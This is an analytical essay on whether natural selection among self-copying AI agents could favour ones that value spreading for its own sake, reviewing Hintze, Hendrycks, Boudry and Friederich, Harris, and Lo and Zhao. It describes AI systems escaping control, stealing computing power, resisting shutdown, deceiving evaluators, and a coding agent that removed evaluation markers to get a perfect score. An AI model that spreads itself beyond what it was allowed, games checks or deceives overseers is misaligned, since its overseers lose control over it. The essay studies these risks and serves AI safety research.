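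The argument depends on whether these texts evolve, and critics doubt that they do so in a Darwinian way. Selection requires that a version of a seed reliably produce personas that resemble its parent more than they resemble other spiral personas, and that such differences affect how often people repost the texts. Lopez's cases show that texts are copied, but they give much weaker evidence for either requirement.

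The personas' resemblance is not good evidence of common descent either, because copies of a model often produce the same thing independently. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same time, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. In another experiment, several agents that could write about anything called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". If one widely used chatbot tends to talk about spirals with users who like mysticism, thousands of people could meet a spiral persona without any of them having read a seed.

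Researchers could test Douglas's account by planting a harmless, arbitrary phrase in some seeds and looking for it in later ones, then comparing how often people repost different versions. If the account is right, the texts should also adapt over time. For instance, when companies retrain their models, seeds that still work should replace those that don't, and some texts might begin to pass between agents without a person reposting them. OpenAI's injections show that a text can get an agent to repeat it, but they came from a system trained to produce such texts. CBINEWS reports that, as of late September 2026, OpenAI had no sign of these attacks outside its training environments. The injections therefore don't show that texts have evolved this ability among ordinary users.

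### Following language models over generations

No one tracked motives across generations in any of these cases. Palisade's chain consisted of exact copies with the same prompt, Anthropic's agents left no successors, and Lopez saw the personas' posts but not what changed inside any lineage of personas.

The experiment that comes closest is in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), which used very small language models. Each model learned to write out a single text, its genome, which was also a program for building and training the next model. If a model made a mistake in writing out the text, its offspring were built from the altered version and could pass the mistake on. Most mistakes broke the program, but harmless ones persisted for generations.

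Hintze first showed that selection could improve copying. A hundred models competed for a fixed budget of computing power, starting from an ancestor that copied its text perfectly 5.5 percent of the time. After 16 generations, the surviving models copied it perfectly 92 percent of the time. An earlier version of the experiment had favoured whichever models were quickest to build. In that version, a mutant that hardly trained its model took 99 of the 100 places for parents in one generation. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

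Hintze then added other material to the text and followed three lines of descent. At each step, each line continued only through the child that did best by a chosen measure.

| Material added to the text | How Hintze chose the child | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A short story | Accurate, cheap copying | Copying became over 20,000 times cheaper. The story lost its title and 40 percent of its length. |
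| 100 facts | Accurate, cheap copying | After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. |
| Instructions for playing a simple game | Score in the game | The model played perfectly by step 107, but a mutation in its copying code had doubled the cost of a typical copy. |

In the first two lines, selection for copying did not protect the story or the facts, and they slowly decayed, much as one would fear for the archive agent. In the third line, selection for the game preserved it, but the copying got worse. If server owners chose archive agents only by how well they served readers, the agents' ability to copy themselves might decay in the same way.

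Each of these models produced its text because training had taught it to, and the story, facts and game played no part in that. None therefore had a reason for copying that it could lose. The experiment tracked what the lineages carried, so it can't show a change from valuing copies as a means to valuing them as an end.

Hintze also let models copy and mutate their weights directly. Many populations gradually lost the ability to reproduce. In twelve populations, a mutation switched off further mutation, so every later child was identical to its parent. Hintze argues that selection tends to favour accurate copying, and that language models, unlike animals, can make it perfect. Exact copies keep their parent's motive, so perfect copying would preserve the original goal if it arose before that goal was lost, but would otherwise make the loss permanent.

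The last experiment used an existing language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as the parent of a child model with random starting weights. The child trained on text that the parent generated, with the genome repeated at regular intervals. After two billion tokens, the child's margin over guessing on standard tests was only about a third of its parent's. It had learned to copy the genome well before then, and many of the copies it made were exact.

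The instructions for replicating survived when most of the parent's knowledge did not. This was largely a result of Hintze's training setup, which showed the child a short genome again and again. But training on an agent's own records could have a similar effect if the commands for copying appeared in them far more often than the reasons for copying.

To track how a motive for spreading changes, researchers would need a lineage that starts with one. They could begin with an agent that copies itself only to keep an archive online, train each successor on its predecessor's work, and offer every generation some servers that are no use to the archive, to see whether it spreads to them anyway. With capable models, this would take a lot of computing time. Hintze estimates that making a hundred reasonably good copies of even Qwen3-0.6B would take about four and a half years on one high-end consumer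 graphics card, although fine-tuning copies of the weights would take far less time.

Hintze ends with a note asking any AI system that reads the paper not to make itself evolve. One reason is that its descendants would compete with people for resources. Another is that its lineage "would, after enough generations, no longer be you". An agent that cared about its archive would have good grounds to take the second reason seriously, but one that cared only about having descendants might not mind.

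## Whether selection among AI systems would be strong enough

Terminal spreaders, the agents that value spreading for its own sake, can replace other agents only if four conditions hold together:

- Agents differ in how much they value spreading, and their successors inherit the difference.
- Terminal spreaders leave more successors than the rest.
- This advantage lasts for enough generations to change the population.
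- An agent can reproduce without serving the original goal.

The biologist Richard Lewontin described natural selection as occurring wherever individuals vary, pass on their traits and reproduce at different rates. AI models meet these conditions, since they differ, newer ones resemble older ones, and people copy some far more than others. But selection couldn't change how much models value spreading if they differed only in other traits, such as speed, price and politeness. And if server owners keep only agents that look after the archive, an agent that neglects it will leave no successors, even if it strongly values spreading.

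### The case for selfish AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will tend to produce selfish AI systems whatever their makers intend. Companies and armies that hand decisions to AI agents will outdo those that don't, and after months without a mistake people will stop checking the agents' work. Some owners will tell their agents never to break the law, while others will tell them only not to get caught. Agents with the looser instruction have more options, so they will tend to do better, and rivals will copy successful designs. Once AI systems develop their own successors, Hendrycks expects the least constrained ones to improve fastest and drift furthest from their original design. Even if people built some altruistic systems, less altruistic ones would outcompete them.

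Hendrycks thinks AI systems could eventually modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. In the earlier archive example, terminal spreaders with a 5 percent advantage grew from 1 percent of the population to half in about 90 generations. With a 0.1 percent advantage, they took about 4,600. At a thousand generations an hour, that growth would take about five minutes with the larger advantage and five hours with the smaller one. If a generation is instead a company's new flagship model, released every six months, it would take 45 years and 2,300 years.

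When new generations of AI systems come slowly, each may also inherit less from the last. In *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) lists copying, modification and imitation as ways for AI systems to retain traits, and counts training a new model from scratch with an old one's architecture and data as modification. A model trained from scratch may have none of the old model's motives, whereas an exact copy has all of them. Selection among a company's half-yearly releases could therefore have few generations to act on and little inheritance between them.

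*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses "selfish" in an unusual sense, for any trait that expands AI systems' influence at people's expense. A system that puts people out of work can therefore be selfish even if it has no concept of a person. Hendrycks expects many agents to preserve themselves because they can't achieve their goals once they stop working, which makes self-preservation a means. The law-breaking agent, too, might care only about the marketing campaign its owners asked for. Even if Hendrycks is right about competition, the winners could be ruthless instrumental spreaders, which spread only to achieve something else.

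*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), an early response on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that Hendrycks drew extreme conclusions from verbal arguments, although evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models. The objection was fair, because how far selection goes depends on numbers that a verbal argument leaves out.

### Breeding AI systems

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have far more puppies than others. Yet breeders often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from mating, and many breeds have become meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody guides the selection.

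By one definition, a population is domesticated when people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by that test, because most choose their own mates. AI models are much more domesticated, since developers decide which ones to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. But domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

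Boudry and Friederich also use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces". Populations can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, and Godfrey-Smith treats each respect as a dimension of a space in which every population has a position. Typical wild animals and plants are in one region of the space, and AI systems seem to be some distance from that region.

| Dimension | Typical natural selection | AI development |
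|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation, sex and recombination | Perhaps copying errors, but more likely designers |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including competitors |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, with whole parts redesigned |
| What decides who reproduces | Blind natural processes | Developers, customers and regulators |

Borrowing and redesign both weaken inheritance. Suppose one company's agent copies itself eagerly and sells well because it is fast. A competitor could borrow the fast code without the eagerness. But borrowing can also help a trait spread. If training data carried the eagerness from one company's models to another's, the trait could become common even if its original lineage didn't grow.

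People's control over reproduction matters most, but competition between companies could undermine it by producing results nobody intended. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has made flying safer, because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. For example, security failures that came to light after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to the airline Pan Am's bankruptcy. They accept that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many uses and engineers understand little of how it works. But breeders worked for centuries without understanding inheritance, and although their crops sometimes turned poisonous, they still decided which plants to grow.

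The comparison with aviation is less reassuring about motives than about accidents. Everyone can see a plane crash, but the archive's readers would notice nothing wrong with an agent that looked after it only to get more copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent must already be selfish before it has anything to hide, so deception can't explain how selfishness arose. Selection could explain it only if selfishness built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. This is a good answer to an argument from selection alone. But retraining might turn copying into an end in itself without any selection for it, and that motive would then persist unless selection removed it.

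### Whether selection needs an existing drive

Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models, unlike living things, have no drives of their own. Living things die unless they keep taking in energy and repairing themselves, and natural selection turned this need into an urge to survive, grow and reproduce. A language model is active only while it processes an input, and if its power supply fails, the data centre's staff restore it. People also select models for usefulness, so Heylighen expects the models to become submissive and flattering rather than competitive.

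Heylighen also doubts that models would pursue power or resources as a means to other goals. No planner can examine every route to a goal, because there are too many. Even a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Language models avoid this problem by choosing steps that seem plausible given what humans have written, and a plan such as turning people into paperclips never does. This may rule out bizarre plans, but not ordinary ones such as starting another copy when a server fails.

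The strongest reply about drives is still that selection could produce them in the models' descendants. Heylighen's own account of evolution supports this, because he describes selection gradually refining an external force into an internal drive.

Shkolnikov (2026) demonstrated this on a very small scale in *Artificial Id*. A simulated bacterium moved around a dish, partly controlled by a program with twenty adjustable numbers. Each of these controllers had a limited lifetime, which ran down twenty times more slowly near food. When it expired, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen surviving controller took over the same body. The controllers received no goal or reward, and no information about how long they had left.

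In one version, the food moved and the body's built-in guidance was out of date. Over 100 lifetimes, the population's share of time near food rose from 3.4 percent to between 68 and 86 percent. In another version, Shkolnikov reversed the food sensor halfway through. Populations that were still evolving acquired the new steering rule, while controllers that could no longer change steered away from the food.

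The simulated bacteria came to seek food rather than descendants, much as animals do. Shkolnikov also chose the rule that tied survival to food, and redesigned the dish after the winning controllers in the first version just pushed steadily backwards without using their sensors. The experiment still shows that selection can produce something like a drive where none existed. It doesn't answer Heylighen's point that people select language models for usefulness, but that point holds only while people control which models reproduce.

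### When people no longer control reproduction

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what they call feral AI systems, populations that have escaped human control and reproduce on their own. If such systems varied and competed for computing time and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to seek dominance and resist shutdown. They quote a description of an imaginary "Robotic Park", a walled jungle where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners reproduce. They accept that a malicious group might set up such a contest, or that someone might release AI systems by mistake.

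Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. In a release from HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, Müller warned that evolving AI systems would be particularly hard to control. Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that AI is further from the ecosystem scenario than the three suggest. They disagree mainly about how close AI is to escaping control, and much less about what would happen if it did.

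Self-copying alone wouldn't be enough. Palisade Research's chain of identical copies, for example, gave selection no inherited differences to act on.

If archive agents did escape and vary, they would no longer need to please anyone. An agent that steals its computing power can leave successors whether or not readers can find the files, so abandoning the archive could become an advantage. But escape wouldn't necessarily favour agents that want copies for their own sake, since an agent with a very ambitious goal might steal just as many servers. Boudry and Friederich also suspect that highly intelligent AI systems would design their own successors rather than leave them to blind selection.

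### Harris's tree of designs

Harris models evolution among AI systems that design their own successors. Mutations in DNA are usually small, and later mutations can reverse them, but an AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore arranges all possible programs in a tree. The original program is at the root, each program's possible successors branch from it, and no branch returns to an earlier design.

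Two quantities determine how the population changes. *Q*ₙₘ is the probability that program *m* designs program *n* as its successor. The fitness of program *m*, *f*ₘ, is the amount of computing power people give to its successors. People control *f*, since they can refuse to run a successor, but not *Q*, since they can't choose what a program will design.

A program with high fitness may design poor successors, so its long-run success depends on its whole line of descent. If one unit of program *n* has *Z*ₙ(*s*) units of descendants after *s* generations, its lineage exponent is

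*g*ₙ = the limit of *Z*ₙ(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* grows

A lineage's exponent is the average factor by which it multiplies per generation in the long run. Suppose one archive agent leaves three successors but every later generation leaves only 1.1 each, while another agent and all its descendants leave 1.5 each. The first lineage is larger for three generations, but after ten it has about 7 members and the second has about 58. Their exponents are 1.1 and 1.5, and Harris proves that the lineage with the higher exponent takes over when two such lineages compete.

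Selection does not always raise fitness. Without mutation, it never lowers a population's average fitness, but Harris's programs can change completely in every generation. If each program can design only one successor, and that successor is slightly less fit than itself, selection has no better branch to favour and fitness can fall to zero.

Harris shows that fitness approaches its maximum if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and produces only copies like itself. Each good design therefore leaves a permanent line that later design mistakes can't damage, and the fittest lines outgrow the rest. Eventually, almost every program is a locked copy with close to the highest fitness that any design in the tree can reach.

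The design that wins this way needn't be the original one. If locked archive-keepers leave 1.9 successors each and locked terminal spreaders leave 2.0, the terminal spreaders take over, and locking makes the result permanent.

Harris also considers a version in which people partly misjudge the programs. A program's fitness is the sum of contributions from real usefulness and from deceiving evaluators, and successors inherit the two independently. With locking and limited fitness, the population approaches the maximum of both, because a program that is strong in only one has a lower total. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still cheat on the tests, but they would gain nothing by deceiving people.

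The same proof works for any trait that adds to fitness in this way. If administrators allocated servers based partly on how well agents served readers and partly on how persuasively they asked for more copies, selection would maximise both traits. The model includes only what programs do, so the agents might want copies as an end in themselves or as a means of maintaining the archive. The model also assumes that the two traits don't compete, but an agent that spends more time persuading administrators has less time for readers.

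These results would still hold if people didn't set fitness and *f* instead measured the computing power that agents earned or stole. But people could then no longer use *f* to favour usefulness, and with locking the population would converge on the designs that were best at gathering computing power. Those might be terminal spreaders or agents building an endless archive. Harris's model can't show how people would lose control, because it leaves out how AI systems might communicate with each other and respond to what people do.

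### When agents steer their own adaptation

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares selection alone with selection among agents that also learn and experiment. In each generation of the model, every agent takes one of two actions, only one of which produces offspring. Nobody knows in advance which one it will be, so a lineage grows fastest if the share of its members taking each action matches that action's chance of producing offspring.

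Lo and Zhao then raise one action's chance of success from 40 to 60 percent. Only one agent in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and the rest lose some growth until they adapt. The table shows how long the population takes, on average, to get rid of 99 percent of that loss.

| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection among fixed behaviours | 145 |
| Selection, plus inherited learning that closes 10 percent of the gap each generation | 22 |
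| The same, plus one experimental variant each generation | 6.2 |
| The same, but keeping the best of ten variants | 3.9 |

Learning and experiment also weaken selection. As other agents learn to behave almost as well as the rare ones that started with the best behaviour, they leave almost as many offspring. Similarly, archive-keepers that learned to spread as effectively as terminal spreaders could keep their share of the population without changing what they want.

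But agents improve only by the standard that an evaluator applies. If the standard is wrong, they approach the wrong behaviour just as quickly, and trying more variants speeds this up. Lo and Zhao give the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, in which one agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluators used to detect made-up tool use. In the model, selection eventually corrects such errors, because agents with the best behaviour still leave more offspring. But this correction can be extremely slow when the evaluator's standard is nearly right.

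That slowness is useful for the archive, because selection favours agents that leave more copies, while a sensible evaluator would reward agents for keeping the archive available. If the evaluator in Lo and Zhao's model held agents at 55 percent when 60 percent is best for growth, a rival lineage at 60 percent that started as one agent in 10,000 would need roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population. If the agents had stayed at 40 percent, it would need about 114. Agents that steer their own adaptation could therefore keep serving the archive for a very long time if doing so slowed their growth only slightly.

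If AI systems judged their successors by the number of copies, experiment would move them towards spreading, and much faster than selection could. Selection wouldn't correct this mistake, because it also favours systems with more copies.

### Guarding the original goal

An agent that cares about the archive has good reason to judge its successors by how well they look after it. The agent could also copy itself exactly, or make fewer copies.

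Exact copying is the easiest protection. Boudry and Friederich report that cells initially miscopy about one unit of DNA in 100,000, and that after repairs the rate is generally no more than one in ten billion per generation. Software can do better by computing a checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if any part of a file does, and discarding copies with the wrong code. Copying errors are therefore a minor threat to an agent that tries to make exact copies.

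The main drawback of exact copying is that the copies don't improve. Suppose a rival lineage starts as 1 percent of the population and no fitter than the archive-keepers, but its relative fitness then rises by 1 percent each generation. It would make up half the population after about 31 generations, compared with about 460 if it had a constant 1 percent advantage. An agent could try to keep its goal fixed while improving everything else. That is easy if the goal is a line in its instructions, but much harder if the goal is encoded in the same weights as its skills.

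An agent that wants better successors therefore has to check them. Suppose that redesign changes the goal of one successor in a hundred, and that a check catches 99 percent of these. Then one successor in 10,000 has a changed goal and passes the check. If all agents left the same number of successors, half the lineage would have lost the goal after about 6,900 generations with the check, or about 69 without it. The check might work less well on successors that understand it. Like Harris's human evaluators, a parent that judges successors by their behaviour may end up selecting those that are good at passing the check.

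Checking also uses resources that a less careful lineage can spend on copying. A check that takes 5 percent of an agent's resources slows its copying as much as spending 5 percent on the archive did in the earlier example, so a lineage that never checks could take over as quickly as the terminal spreaders did there.

Careful checking may be less of a disadvantage than this, because it also catches successors that don't work, which a careless lineage would waste resources on. Agents that value spreading as an end in itself may have to check as well. An agent that wants more copies of itself, for example, has reason to reject successors that want something else. Only agents that don't care what their successors are like can skip checking entirely.

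Making fewer copies leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong. If an archive agent runs on three servers and replaces each copy with an improved one every year, it produces 30 successors in ten years. If one successor in 10,000 loses the goal unnoticed, the chance that at least one of the 30 does so is about 0.3 percent. At the same rate, an agent that produced a million successors would have about a hundred that lost the goal.

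But limiting copies works only if other agents can't take the servers that the archive agent leaves free. If any agent can copy itself onto a free server, a lineage that stops at three copies may soon be outnumbered by lineages that keep copying. An agent with a modest goal therefore has its own reason to want people to keep control over which AI systems can reproduce.
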